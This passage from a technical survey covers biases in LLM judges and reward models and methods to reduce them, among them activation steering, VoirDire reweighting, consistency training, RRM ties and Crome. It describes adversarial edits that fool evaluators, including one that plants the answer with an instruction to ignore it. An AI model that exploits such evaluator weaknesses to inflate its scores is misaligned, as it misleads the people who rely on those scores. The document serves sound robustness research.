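Zhou and colleagues then trained evaluators to resist these edits. They used GPT-4o to write extra losing answers that contained subtle errors and prominently displayed one of the biased features. A judge based on Qwen2.5-7B had a BSR of 26.9% before training, 20.7% after training on ordinary pairs, and 10.8% after training that included the new pairs. For a reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B, the rate was 31.2% with standard training and 9.3% with the new method. Most of the gain seems to come from the data. In a reward model based on Qwen2.5-7B, adding the new pairs to standard training cut the rate from 33.3% to 14.4%, and also changing the training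 objective cut it only to 12.2%.

The trained evaluators did better on the edited pairs than on the originals. The Llama reward model ranked 77.2% of the original pairs correctly and 83.7% of the edited ones. If it had learned to ignore the features, the two figures should have been close. It may instead have learned to penalize them, as the models that Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned seem to have done with lists and flattery. BSR can't detect this fault, because the worse answer in this test nearly always has the features.

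### Looking inside the judge

All of these audits change the text and check whether the verdict changes. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) also examined activations, the lists of numbers a language model computes at each layer as it reads. They gave seven judges 4,500 answers to score from 1 to 10, with and without cues such as a claim about who wrote the answer or what other reviewers thought.

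Unfavourable cues lowered the average score by between 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) and 0.94 points (Qwen3-14B). Favourable cues had much less effect, and some lowered scores. Telling Llama-3.1-8B that 87% of reviewers had found an answer unhelpful lowered its score by 1.56 points on average. Telling it that 92% had found the answer helpful also lowered the score, by about 0.46. A claim that someone had carefully revised the answer raised scores by about 0.78. A test that used only favourable cues would have missed most of this judge's sensitivity.

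To find the bias inside a model, Xu and colleagues recorded the activations for the same answer with and without a cue and took the difference. They kept cases where the cue had moved the score by at least two points and summarised the differences as a direction $v$. For each kind of cue, three to five directions captured most of the change. They then tested whether moving the activations along $v$ would change the score without any change in the text:

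$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $h$ is the list of activations at one layer and $\alpha$ sets the size of the push. With a positive $\alpha$, the judge scored a clean answer as though it carried the cue. With a negative $\alpha$, its score for an answer with the cue returned almost to normal. Pushes of the same size in random directions had at most a tenth of the effect. A direction taken from a different kind of cue had less than half the effect of the right one but still several times that of a random one, so the biases partly overlap inside the model.

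The directions also helped to predict unfair scores. A simple linear model used them to estimate whether a cue would lower an answer's score by at least one point. On three sets of questions not used in its training, it had an AUC of 0.82, meaning that if one unfair and one fair score were picked at random, the model would assign the higher risk to the unfair one 82% of the time. Guessing would give 0.5, and a language model given only the text achieved 0.63. A more complex predictor did better on familiar kinds of question, but its AUC fell to 0.75 on the new ones.

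Xu and colleagues present the steering as a test of cause and effect, not as a way to correct a judge. Steering needs access to the model's internals, which companies do not give users of their commercial models. Correcting scores this way would also require knowing which answers to correct and by how much. Prediction is closer to practical use, since a user of an open model could send the riskiest scores to a person for review.

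### Simple corrections

*Judging the Judges* compared several ways to improve a judge by changing how it is asked. The most successful combined three of them, having the judge reason step by step, score the answers against five criteria before choosing, and then repeat the comparison with the answers in the opposite order. If the two verdicts disagreed, the result was a tie. On 400 pairs with human verdicts, agreement with people rose from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude, from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 65.0% to 69.5% for Llama. It hardly changed for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. After correction for multiple comparisons, the gains for Claude and Flash remain significant, but Llama's does not. Step-by-step reasoning alone raised Claude's agreement to 65.2%, a gain that remains significant under only one of the study's two tests.

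Part of the improvement may come from ties. People called a tie in 24% of these pairs and Flash in only 4%, so turning Flash's inconsistent verdicts into ties will increase its agreement with people even if it removes no bias. Consistent with this, on a second benchmark where one answer was always better, swapping the order lowered accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3% for GPT-4o and from 83.5% to 76.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude's gain must have another cause, since Claude already called ties as often as people did, and the combined method halved that rate.

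Improving a judge's agreement with people did not always reduce its bias. The combined method raised Claude's agreement by 11.5 points, but it also raised Claude's style bias from 0.68 to 0.73 and gave both Claude and GPT-4o a preference for longer answers that neither had before. Step-by-step reasoning alone did more to reduce style bias, lowering it to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Testers who choose a correction based on agreement with people should therefore rerun the paired rewrites after applying it.

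The study recommends either telling judges to ignore formatting or giving both answers the same format before judging, though it tested neither. The second option is safer because it removes differences such as bold type before the judge sees the answers. However, it can also remove content, since tables and code blocks sometimes carry part of an answer.

Length is harder for a program to equalise without changing what an answer says. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues proposed a statistical adjustment for a benchmark in which a judge compares each model's answers with a fixed baseline model's. They fit a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the models compared, the difference in length and the question, then use it to estimate how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

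A simplified version shows the idea. Let $d$ be the difference in length, in standard units, and suppose the regression gives

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(0 + 0.8\,d).$$

If a model's answers are typically one unit longer than the baseline's, the model wins about 69% of the time. Setting $d=0$ gives an adjusted win rate of 50%, so length accounts for the whole lead.

This correction needs only the judge's past verdicts, with no rewrites or further access to the judge. But it relies on the correlation between length and winning among existing answers, so it removes credit for useful detail as well as any bonus for padding. It also corrects a model's overall win rate rather than the verdict on a particular answer, so it is more useful for a leaderboard than for choosing training data.

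### Why averaging judges keeps a shared bias

Another common remedy is to average the scores of several judges, which reduces noise but not a bias the judges share. Suppose each judge's score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1.0 and every judge adds 0.5 for markdown. With one judge, the bonus is half the size of the noise. With 20 judges, the noise in the average falls to $1/\sqrt{20} \approx 0.22$, but the bonus is still 0.5, more than twice the noise. Averaging therefore makes the scores more consistent, but it also makes the markdown version of an equally good answer more likely to outscore the plain one.

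Averaging across judges helps when they have opposite biases. In the length test, Claude's slight preference for short answers would offset a little of Llama's preference for long ones. Averaging can't help much with markdown, because none of the five judges disfavoured it overall.

Giving more weight to judges that agree with the rest can make matters worse, because they may agree on the bias. Shin and Sala prove that scores alone can't settle the question. In the simplest version of their model, the judges' scores for an item are

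$$x = uq + vc.$$

Here $x$ is the vector of scores that the judges give an item, $q$ is the item's quality, and $c$ is the strength of an irrelevant feature, such as polish. The vectors $u$ and $v$ describe how much each judge's score changes with $q$ and $c$, respectively. We assume that $u$ and $v$ are orthogonal and have equal length, and that $q$ and $c$ are independent and normally distributed with the same variance.

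Now choose any angle $\theta$ and define

$$u_\theta = u\cos\theta + v\sin\theta, \qquad v_\theta = -u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta,$$
$$q_\theta = q\cos\theta + c\sin\theta, \qquad c_\theta = -q\sin\theta + c\cos\theta.$$

Multiplying out gives $u_\theta q_\theta + v_\theta c_\theta = uq + vc$, so every score is unchanged. The new $q_\theta$ and $c_\theta$ are also independent and normal with the same spread. Nobody could therefore tell from the scores alone, however many there were, whether quality moves the judges in pattern $u$ or $u_\theta$. At 90 degrees, quality and polish swap roles.

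Real scores are less symmetrical, so a statistical method may separate two patterns, but we still can't tell from the scores alone which one is quality. A paired rewrite provides that information. If the rewrite changes polish but not quality, $uq$ is the same in both versions, so subtracting one set of scores from the other cancels it and leaves the pattern $v$.

### VoirDire

Shin and Sala's method, VoirDire, uses this difference to correct a panel's scores. It has four steps:

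1. **Measure the shifts.** Make $m$ pairs for each of $k$ kinds of rewrite, and have every judge score both versions. For each pair, let $\Delta$ be the list of changes in the judges' scores.
2. **Summarise them in a matrix.** With $M = km$ pairs in total, calculate

$$\bar G = \frac{1}{M}\sum \Delta\Delta^{\top}.$$

Each entry in this second-moment matrix is the average product of two judges' shifts, so it is large when both judges' scores shift strongly in the same direction. A covariance matrix would subtract each judge's average shift first, which would remove a consistent bias that shifts scores by the same amount in every pair.

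3. **Attenuate the scores.** Shrink the part of each item's scores that follows the patterns in $\bar G$:

$$\tilde x = x - \alpha\,\frac{\bar G x}{\lambda_{\max}}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $\bar G$ and measures the strength of the main pattern in $\bar G$. With $\alpha=1$, the correction removes that pattern entirely and weaker patterns partly.

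4. **Weight the judges.** Choose weights $w$ that make this ratio as large as possible:

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(w^{\top}\tilde x)}{w^{\top}\bar G w + \rho\lVert w\rVert^2}.$$

The numerator grows as the panel's score better separates the items, and the denominator grows as the rewrites change that score more. $\rho$ discourages extreme weights.

#### An example with two judges

Suppose every rewrite raises the first judge's score by 1.0 and the second's by 0.2. Then

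$$\bar G = \begin{pmatrix} 1.00 & 0.20 \\ 0.20 & 0.04 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lambda_{\max} = 1.04.$$

A covariance matrix would contain only zeros here because the shift never varies. The scores in the next table are centred, so 0 is each judge's average.

| Item's scores | With half attenuation ($\alpha=0.5$) | With full attenuation ($\alpha=1$) |
|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.1) | (0, 0) |
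| (−0.2, 1.0) | (−0.2, 1.0) | (−0.2, 1.0) |
| (0.8, 1.2) | (0.3, 1.1) | (−0.2, 1.0) |
| (1.0, 1.0) | (0.42, 0.88) | (−0.15, 0.77) |

The first item's scores exactly match the effect of the rewrite, so full attenuation reduces them to zero. The second item's scores are orthogonal to that effect, so they do not change. The third item's scores are the sum of the first two, so only the part that comes from the second remains.

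The method reduces an item's scores of (1.0, 0.2) to zero whether its author polished it or it is a very good answer of a kind that only the first judge rates highly. The last row shows a milder version of the problem. An answer that both judges rate one point above average loses almost half the length of its score vector, because the pattern (1.0, 1.0) partly overlaps with (1.0, 0.2).

The weights can recover some of this. A plain average of the two judges moves by 0.6 under the rewrite. Weights of −0.25 and 1.25 also sum to one, and with them the panel's score does not move at all:

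$$-0.25\times 1.0 + 1.25\times 0.2 = 0.$$

The new weights give the item at (1.0, 1.0) a score of 1.0, with or without attenuation. In effect, the panel uses the first judge to estimate how much polish has inflated the second judge's score. This makes the combined score noisier. If each judge has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1.0, the noise in the combined score has a standard deviation of 0.71 with the plain average and 1.27 with the new weights. The term with $\rho$ limits this increase.

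If real quality also moves the judges' scores by (1.0, 0.2), no weights can help, because any that cancel polish also cancel quality. Shin and Sala's theorem about attenuation assumes that quality and the irrelevant features move the scores in orthogonal directions. That is unlikely to hold exactly, since most judges give higher scores to both good answers and polished ones. A tester could check by editing the content of some answers and comparing the resulting shifts with $\bar G$. VoirDire does not include this check. It chooses $\alpha$ using a set of human-labeled items, where strong attenuation should perform poorly if it removes too much of the quality signal.

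Flawed rewrites cause a similar loss. If a rewrite for concision drops claims, $\bar G$ includes the judges' response to the missing content, so the method treats sensitivity to content as a bias.

### What VoirDire achieved

Shin and Sala tested the method on 12 datasets. A panel of 11 judges predicted human ratings on six of them, and a panel of 20 predicted labels or preferences on the other six. All the judges were open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows half of the results, along with those of the best existing method they tried on each dataset.

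| Dataset | Measure | Plain average | Best existing method | VoirDire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, 1 to 5 stars | Mean error | 1.089 | 0.694 | 0.508 |
| Coherence of summaries, 1 to 5 | Mean error | 0.753 | 0.729 | 0.701 |
| Ratings of research papers, 1 to 10 | Mean error | 2.483 | 1.957 | 1.862 |
| Chatbot Arena preferences | Accuracy | 55.1% | 59.6% | 64.6% |
| RewardBench 2, as pairs | Accuracy | 59.6% | 60.5% | 65.8% |
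| Toxic comments | Accuracy | 71.5% | 74.7% | 73.9% |

VoirDire performed best on every dataset except the toxic comments. Compared with the best existing method on each dataset, it reduced rating error by an average of 7.4% and raised accuracy on the other tasks by an average of 2.2 percentage points.

The correction needed few rewrites. The main experiments used 32 pairs for each kind of rewrite and between two and six kinds per dataset. Doubling the number of pairs to 64 added little, and eight were enough for most of the gain on the rating tasks. For the Yelp reviews, the four chosen kinds of rewrite made the text more concise, turned lists into prose, put a quotation mark in front of each line, or wrapped the text in a pair of tags. With 11 judges, this took $4\times 32\times 11 = 1{,}408$ extra scores.

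Those numbers understate the role of human labels. Making a pair requires no labels, but Shin and Sala set aside 10% to 15% of each dataset and used the labels on that portion to choose the kinds of rewrite and the settings. They chose from 12 to 53 candidates per dataset. A user with hundreds of labels could instead fit the judges' weights to them directly, but the study doesn't compare VoirDire with that simpler approach.

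The two corrections helped on different datasets. On the Yelp reviews, nearly all of the gain came from attenuation. On Chatbot Arena, the weights alone reached 64.9%, slightly better than the weights and attenuation together. On three datasets, the value of $\alpha$ chosen using the labelled items was 0, which means no attenuation. Attenuation can also increase the error when the scores are used with other methods. When Shin and Sala took a plain average of the attenuated scores on the Yelp reviews, the error rose from 1.089 to 1.605.

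Some of the improvement on ratings may have little to do with bias. Mean error penalises a panel that is always one star too generous, even if it ranks every review correctly. The attenuation formula applies to the raw scores, so it can change their overall level as well as their order. A change in level is less likely to explain the gains in accuracy on preferences. Noise could also explain some of the improvement, because it too enters $\bar G$. A judge whose scores vary randomly looks sensitive to every rewrite and tends to get less weight, which would improve a panel even if no judge had a style bias. Scoring the same text twice would show how much of each judge's sensitivity is noise.

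#### Known biases and unseen rewrites

A separate experiment measured the bias directly by having ten judges score answers before and after GPT-4 added either fake references or rich formatting with emojis. The figures are the average absolute change in the panel's score on a scale of 1 to 10. Principal component analysis (PCA) weights judges by the main pattern in their scores, and CARE-SVD is meant to separate quality from shared biases using the scores alone.

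| Method | Rich formatting | Fake references |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 1.283 | 0.876 |
| Plain average | 0.506 | 0.325 |
| CARE-SVD | 0.418 | 0.286 |
| VoirDire | 0.304 | 0.234 |

PCA did worst, as we would expect if the judges' main shared pattern included the bias. VoirDire reduced the plain average's shift by about 40% for formatting and 28% for references. Shin and Sala did not measure whether the corrected panel could still tell good answers from bad ones. The full attenuation they used here can shrink score differences that reflect quality along with the bias.

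They also tested whether the correction works on rewrites not used to calibrate it. For calibration, they replaced the original formatting edits with numbered points, text divided into panels, or added icons, and the original references with a claim of expertise, a source line at the top, or a made-up footnote. They compared each substitute's improvement over PCA with the improvement from calibrating on the tested edit itself. For fake references, every substitute kept 91% to 103% of that improvement, including the three that changed only formatting. For rich formatting, the formatting substitutes kept 72% to 81% and the reference substitutes 60% to 75%.

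For formatting, these percentages overstate the benefit because PCA is a weak starting point. Keeping 77% of an improvement from 1.283 to 0.304 leaves a shift of about 0.53, slightly worse than the plain average's 0.506. By the same calculation, the best of the six substitutes gives 0.49. For fake references, the substitutes give between 0.22 and 0.29, all better than the plain average. Calibrating on a related rewrite therefore worked well for fake references but gave almost no advantage over plain averaging for formatting. A user who knows which bias matters should calibrate on rewrites that closely imitate it, and an automated search such as BiasScope could suggest which ones to try.

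The judges in these experiments were all small, and their panels left plenty of room for improvement. On Chatbot Arena, the plain average chose correctly between two answers only 55% of the time. Larger judges make fewer errors, and they may share more of their biases if they were trained similarly. Nobody has yet shown whether the same correction would help a panel of leading models.

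## Training on rewritten pairs

VoirDire corrects a panel's scores but leaves the judges unchanged. Developers who can retrain an evaluator have two ways to use rewrites as training data. Data augmentation adds each rewrite as an extra example with its own label. A consistency penalty adds a term to the training loss that grows with the gap between an answer's score and its rewrite's score.

Wu and colleagues tried both on a Llama 3 reward model. They trained it on HelpSteer2, a collection of answers with human ratings, and had Llama-3-70B paraphrase every answer. Let $f$ be the score of an original answer, $g$ the score of its paraphrase, and $s$ the rating that people gave the original. For each answer, the two objectives to minimise are

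$$\text{augmentation:}\quad (f-s)^2+(g-s)^2, \qquad\qquad \text{consistency:}\quad (f-s)^2+a\,(f-g)^2.$$

The number $a$ sets the strength of the penalty, and the main experiment used $a=10$. Both objectives reach zero when $f=g=s$. They differ in which errors they penalize most when the model can't fit every rating, as is normal with real data.

### Augmentation already contains a consistency penalty

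Wu and colleagues included augmentation as a control, to see whether consistency training helps merely by supplying more text. Some algebra that is not in their paper shows that the control also includes a mild form of the treatment. Let $m=(f+g)/2$ be the average of the two scores. Then $f=m+\tfrac{1}{2}(f-g)$ and $g=m-\tfrac{1}{2}(f-g)$. When we substitute these into the augmentation objective and expand, the cross terms cancel:

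$$(f-s)^2+(g-s)^2 = 2(m-s)^2+\tfrac{1}{2}(f-g)^2.$$

The last term is a consistency penalty with a weight of ½. With $a=10$, the consistency objective weights the squared gap 20 times as heavily. Suppose the rating is 3. If the original scores 4 and the paraphrase 2, the augmentation loss is 2 and the consistency loss is 41. If both score 4, the augmentation loss is still 2 but the consistency loss is only 1, so in this example only consistency training favors matching scores.

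The experiment therefore varies the strength of the penalty as well as the kind of training. Training with $(f-s)^2+(g-s)^2+9.5(f-g)^2$ could separate the two, because it keeps the labels on the paraphrases but raises the weight on the gap to 10.

The objectives also differ in kind, as a very simple case shows. Suppose polished answers have $z=1$, plain ones have $z=-1$, and ratings follow $s=\beta z$ because careful writers also get more right. The model sees only the polish and gives each answer a score of $bz$. A paraphrase keeps a fraction $k$ of the polish, so it scores $kbz$. Minimising each objective gives

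$$b_{\text{aug}}=\beta\,\frac{1+k}{1+k^2}, \qquad b_{\text{cons}}=\frac{\beta}{1+a(1-k)^2}.$$

The table shows how much of the original style bonus $\beta$ remains when $a=10$.

| Effect of the paraphrase on polish | Augmentation | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Reverses it ($k=-1$) | 0% | 2% |
| Removes it ($k=0$) | 100% | 9% |
| Halves it ($k=0.5$) | 120% | 29% |
| Leaves it alone ($k=1$) | 100% | 100% |

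Augmentation removes the bonus for polish entirely if each paraphrase reverses the style, because polish then no longer predicts the rating. It has no effect if every paraphrase comes out in the same neutral style. If paraphrasing halves the polish, the bonus grows, because the model learns to give the same rating for less polish. Paraphrases from a single model probably drift towards one style, which would favour consistency training.

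In the same formula, "polish" could stand for any feature that paraphrasing changes, including useful detail that the paraphraser tends to drop. A strong consistency penalty would then reduce the weight on that useful detail too.

### Results on reWordBench

Wu and colleagues tested the three models on the original RewardBench pairs and on the edited versions in reWordBench. The table gives ranking accuracy in percent and the drop in percentage points.

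| Category | Training | Original pairs | Edited pairs | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Standard | 93.6 | 78.3 | 15.3 |
| | Augmentation | 93.0 | 80.8 | 12.2 |
| | Consistency | 90.5 | 82.6 | 7.9 |
| Chat Hard | Standard | 70.6 | 54.1 | 16.6 |
| | Augmentation | 67.5 | 54.6 | 12.9 |
| | Consistency | 66.4 | 57.7 | 8.7 |
| Safety | Standard | 84.6 | 75.3 | 9.2 |
| | Augmentation | 79.8 | 72.6 | 7.2 |
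| | Consistency | 78.9 | 73.1 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | Standard | 86.6 | 65.9 | 20.7 |
| | Augmentation | 85.2 | 67.0 | 18.2 |
| | Consistency | 84.9 | 69.1 | 15.8 |

Consistency training gave the smallest drop in accuracy from original to edited pairs in every category, but a drop can shrink because accuracy on the original pairs fell. On Chat Hard, where the differences between answers are subtle, the drop was about 8 points smaller than with standard training. Accuracy was 4.2 points lower on the original pairs and 3.6 points higher on the edited ones, so slightly more than half of the reduction came from lower accuracy on the originals. On Chat and Reasoning, most of the reduction came from higher accuracy on the edited pairs.

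The exception is Safety, where the consistency-trained model did worse than the standard one on both the original and the edited pairs, so its smaller drop between the two is not an improvement. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because HelpSteer2 has no explicit safety examples. But it has no explicit maths or code examples either, and accuracy on edited Reasoning pairs still rose.

The model was trained only on paraphrases, but its robustness improved mostly on other edits. On Chat Hard, the drop under paraphrasing was 6.6 points with standard training and 6.4 with consistency training, while the average drop under the other edits fell from 17.1 to 8.9. One possible reason is that some paraphrases change which answer is better, and no training should remove that part of the drop. Raising $a$ also made the model steadily more robust to a very different edit, which quotes the right answer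 before the question with an instruction to ignore it. This is further evidence that the strength of the penalty matters.

To test whether robustness helps in practice, Wu and colleagues drew 64 answers to each question from a language model and had the consistency-trained and standard reward models score them. Llama-3-70B then compared the two reward models' top-scoring answers and preferred the consistency-trained model's choice in up to 59% of cases. Among pairs of answers within three tokens of each other in length, the figure was 58% on RewardBench questions and 57% on another set. After the researchers fine-tuned the language model on the chosen answers, the figure was 52%.

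Each length-matched figure comes from 100 to 250 comparisons, so the margin of error is 6 to 10 points and the 52% could easily be due to chance. The same model wrote the paraphrases and served as the judge. These comparisons did not include the augmentation-trained model, so they don't show that consistency training is the better choice for selecting answers.

### Ties without rewriting

HelpSteer2 has a rating for each answer, but most preference data only records which of two answers won. The natural way to say that a difference should not count is a tie-labelled pair, which is a training pair marked as equally good. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, found a way to make such pairs without rewriting anything. They match each question with answers to other questions and follow two rules:

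- An answer written for the question beats an answer written for a different one.
- Two answers written for different questions tie.

Each original pair yields 14 new ones, eight with a winner and six ties. If bold type appears in 60% of winning answers and 30% of losing ones, it appears in 45% of both winners and losers in the eight new pairs with a winner, because each group mixes former winners and losers. Bold type therefore no longer predicts the result. This works for any feature, including ones nobody has thought of. The method also avoids off-target changes because it leaves the answers unchanged.

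Liu and colleagues trained one 9-billion-parameter model on 700,000 ordinary pairs and another on a mixture of 2.4 million. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% with the first model to 84.2% with the second. Accuracy rose by 14 points on Chat Hard but fell by 4 on Reasoning. In best-of-64 selection, the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 40.5% to 62.8%, and the chosen answers were about 40% shorter.

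They also planted a spurious feature by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the winning answers in the training data. The model trained on the mixture was less likely than the ordinary one to choose answers that opened with this phrase.

Most of these gains apparently came from the pairs with a winner rather than the ties. When the researchers left out the ties and trained a policy against the resulting reward model, the policy's length-adjusted win rate fell only from 52.5% to 51.7%, and its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, rose from 8.31 to 8.44.

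Later researchers have reused the method. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) found the comparisons with off-topic answers effective. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) used the whole method as a baseline, but its tied pairs needed substantial adaptation because the standard Bradley-Terry loss requires every pair to have a winner.

### Crome

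In June 2025, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, combined ties like these with rewrites of content. Their method, Crome, comes from Google DeepMind and has five steps:

1. Gemini 2.0 Flash reads a question with its winning and losing answers and names five attributes that should determine quality, such as accuracy and completeness.
2. It makes the winning answer worse in one attribute at a time. The original wins each of these new pairs.
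3. It makes the losing answer better in one attribute at a time. The improved version wins.
4. A program matches pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, with an unrelated question and labels them as ties.
5. A reward model trained on the original data scores every new pair. The pair stays only if the model's probability differs from the label by more than 0.2, counting a tie as 0.5.

The resulting dataset is about 3.5 times as large as the original 60,000 pairs. Gemini edits only the attributes that should affect the score, so nobody has to list the spurious ones.

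The training data includes ties because content edits can also change presentation. In one example, a user asks for a table of two causes of global warming. To make the answer less clear, Gemini removed an explanation of how greenhouse gases trap heat and an example about cleared forests. The clearer answer is therefore also longer, and a reward model could learn from this pair to favour length. Labelling the same two answers a tie when they are paired with an unrelated question counteracts that preference.

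The example also shows that Gemini's choice of attributes determines what counts as content and what counts as presentation. Its five attributes for this question include format and conciseness. Including format is reasonable when the user asked for a table, but a model trained this way learns to respond to whatever layout and length Gemini treats as good.

#### The tie loss

Let $d$ be the difference between the scores of the two answers in a tied pair. Srivastava and colleagues define the tie loss as

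$$\ell(d) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(d)+\log\sigma(-d)\big].$$

This is the usual preference loss averaged over both possible winners. It is smallest when $d=0$, so training should add it to the total. In the paper's main formula, however, it has a minus sign in front, and the appendix repeats this. Read literally, the formula would reward a reward model for scoring tied answers differently. Increasing the gap from 0 to 4 would change this term's contribution from −0.69 to −2.02 and so lower the total loss. The accompanying text says that the term should bring $d$ close to zero, so the minus sign is almost certainly a printing mistake. The correct total is

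$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\text{preferences}}\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{\text{ties}}\ell(d),$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scores of the winner and loser. The experiments used $\lambda=1$.

The tie loss is another consistency penalty, although the paper does not derive this. Since $\sigma(d)\,\sigma(-d)=1/(2+e^{d}+e^{-d})$, and the denominator equals $\big(e^{d/2}+e^{-d/2}\big)^2$,

$$\ell(d)=\log\!\big(e^{d/2}+e^{-d/2}\big)=\log 2+\log\cosh\frac{d}{2}\approx \log 2+\frac{d^2}{8}$$

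for small $d$. The constant has no effect on training, which leaves a penalty on the squared gap with a weight of $\tfrac{1}{8}$. For large gaps, $\ell(d)$ approaches $|d|/2$ and grows much more slowly than a square.

| Training | Penalty on the gap between two versions | Labels it also fits |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | ½ × gap² | The same rating for both versions |
| Consistency | $a$ × gap², with $a=10$ in the experiment | The rating of the original |
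| Tie label | About $\lambda/8$ × gap² for small gaps, then $\lambda/2$ × gap | Preferences in other pairs |

The weights of the first two can be compared directly, but the tie loss measures gaps in log-odds rather than rating points. The tie loss also grows more slowly, which helps when some pairs are faulty. For example, if a rewrite has lost an important claim, its score should be well below the original's. The gradient of a squared penalty increases with the gap between the two scores, while the gradient of the tie loss never exceeds ½ in magnitude per pair when $\lambda=1$.

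#### Results

The table compares standard training, RRM and Crome on a 9-billion-parameter model. The pairwise version reads both answers and picks one, and the Bradley-Terry version scores each answer separately.

| Model | Training | Ordinary test pairs | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | Standard | 74.6% | 81.2% | 60.0% |
| | RRM | 75.2% | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| | Crome | 74.0% | 87.8% | 72.7% |
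| Bradley-Terry | Standard | 74.6% | 79.1% | 61.5% |
| | RRM | 74.8% | 83.5% | 65.7% |
| | Crome | 74.0% | 85.5% | 69.8% |

Crome's largest advantage over RRM was on Safety, where its pairwise model scored 12.4 points higher. On Chat Hard, the Bradley-Terry version of Crome scored 3.3 points lower than RRM. Crome was also slightly less accurate than either alternative on held-out pairs from the original training collection. The other models may have gained a little from spurious attributes that the test pairs share with the training data, but noise in the rewrites could also explain the difference.

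Most of Crome's improvement on reWordBench seems to be a general gain in accuracy. By the paper's measure, the pairwise Crome model lost 19.8% of its accuracy when the pairs were edited and the RRM model lost 21.5%, a small difference. Crome improved accuracy on both original and edited pairs, whereas the consistency penalty improved accuracy on edited pairs but lowered it on the originals.

Some of that gain probably comes from Gemini's knowledge of what makes an answer good, which RRM doesn't use. Srivastava and colleagues repeated the experiment with the weaker Gemma-3-27B in place of Gemini. Crome still beat RRM, which they take as a sign that the causal method matters more than the model behind it. But its lead fell from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench, so the rewriter's ability clearly matters a lot too.

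The reward models were also used to choose among candidate answers. With 32 candidates, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice to RRM's 45% of the time and RRM's to Crome's 22% of the time, with ties in the rest. On harmful requests, 39.4% of the answers Crome chose were harmful, compared with 41.7% for RRM. With only two candidates, both figures were about 32%. All the reward models picked harmful answers more often when there were more candidates, but the increase was smaller for Crome.

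#### Which ties work best

Srivastava and colleagues compared several ways of making the tied pairs:

- **Unrelated questions**, as in the main method.
- **Paraphrases**, which pair an answer with a reworded version, as Wu and colleagues did.
- **Aligned answers**, in which Gemini rewrites the losing answer to match the winner's content while keeping the loser's presentation.
- **A mixture** of unrelated questions and aligned answers.

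Each did better than training on the content edits alone. Unrelated questions gave the best result on RewardBench and aligned answers gave the best result on reWordBench, so the better choice depends on which benchmark matters more.

Ties with unrelated questions have a weakness that aligned answers avoid. A reward model can learn that bold type shouldn't raise the score of an off-topic answer and still use it to choose between two relevant ones. Srivastava and colleagues come close to acknowledging this when they say that their ties teach a model to reward bullet points only if the content is relevant. Training on these ties would remove a simple model's fixed bonus for bullet points, but a large neural network can make the bonus depend on relevance. Only a tied pair of relevant answers directly penalises a bonus of that kind, and creating such a pair requires a rewrite, which risks off-target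 changes.

#### The theorem and its assumption

Crome comes with a theorem about learning from content edits. It treats every attribute as either present or absent and assumes that the true reward depends on only a few of the content attributes and their combinations. Each training pair changes one of $k$ content attributes, and there are $\ell$ spurious attributes and $m$ pairs. The error in the learned weights is then at most proportional to

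$$\frac{4}{k}+\sqrt{\frac{8\log(k+\ell)}{m}}.$$

The number of spurious attributes appears only inside a logarithm, so going from a hundred to a million would make little difference.

The proof assumes that editing content never changes a spurious attribute, so each spurious attribute is the same in both versions and its effect on the score cancels. But the paper's discussion allows that such edits can change spurious attributes. In the global-warming example, removing an explanation also shortened the answer. If every edit that reduces clarity also removes 30 words, no number of pairs can separate the effect of clarity from that of length.

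The theorem also does not cover ties, because they would be unnecessary under its assumption. In the experiments, training without ties gave the worst results of all the variants, which is consistent with the view that real content edits also change presentation.

### Choosing which rewrites to train on

Both RRM and Crome keep only the new pairs that an existing reward model gets wrong or is unsure about. This saves computing time by removing easy examples, but it also concentrates the faulty ones. Suppose 5% of the rewrites have the wrong label, perhaps because an answer that should have got worse did not. If the existing model confidently agrees with 70% of the correct labels and none of the wrong ones, the filter removes 70% of the good pairs and keeps all the bad ones. The share of wrong labels rises to

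$$\frac{0.05}{0.05+0.95\times 0.30}\approx 15\%.$$

RRM's labels are less prone to this problem because an answer to a different question is nearly always worse. Labels for rewrites are worth checking again after the filter.

An independent model can help screen training pairs. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) describes training small judges on answers written by DeepSeek-V3.2. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, compares the two answers in both orders, and the pair is kept only if its verdict on the content is the same each time. Since both models come from one company, they may still share blind spots. *DynaCF* (2026) uses fixed rules for each subject, rather than free-form rewriting, to make the edited versions, then uses these to adjust the weight of each training pair. If the rules can't produce a valid edit for a pair, it keeps its original weight.

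### Separating length from content

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, apply paired rewrites to length alone. They took 50,000 pairs in which people had preferred the longer answer and used GPT-4o-mini to write two kinds of variant. The first kind kept the content and changed the length, for example by adding or removing filler. The second kept the length and made the content worse, for example by replacing a correct detail.

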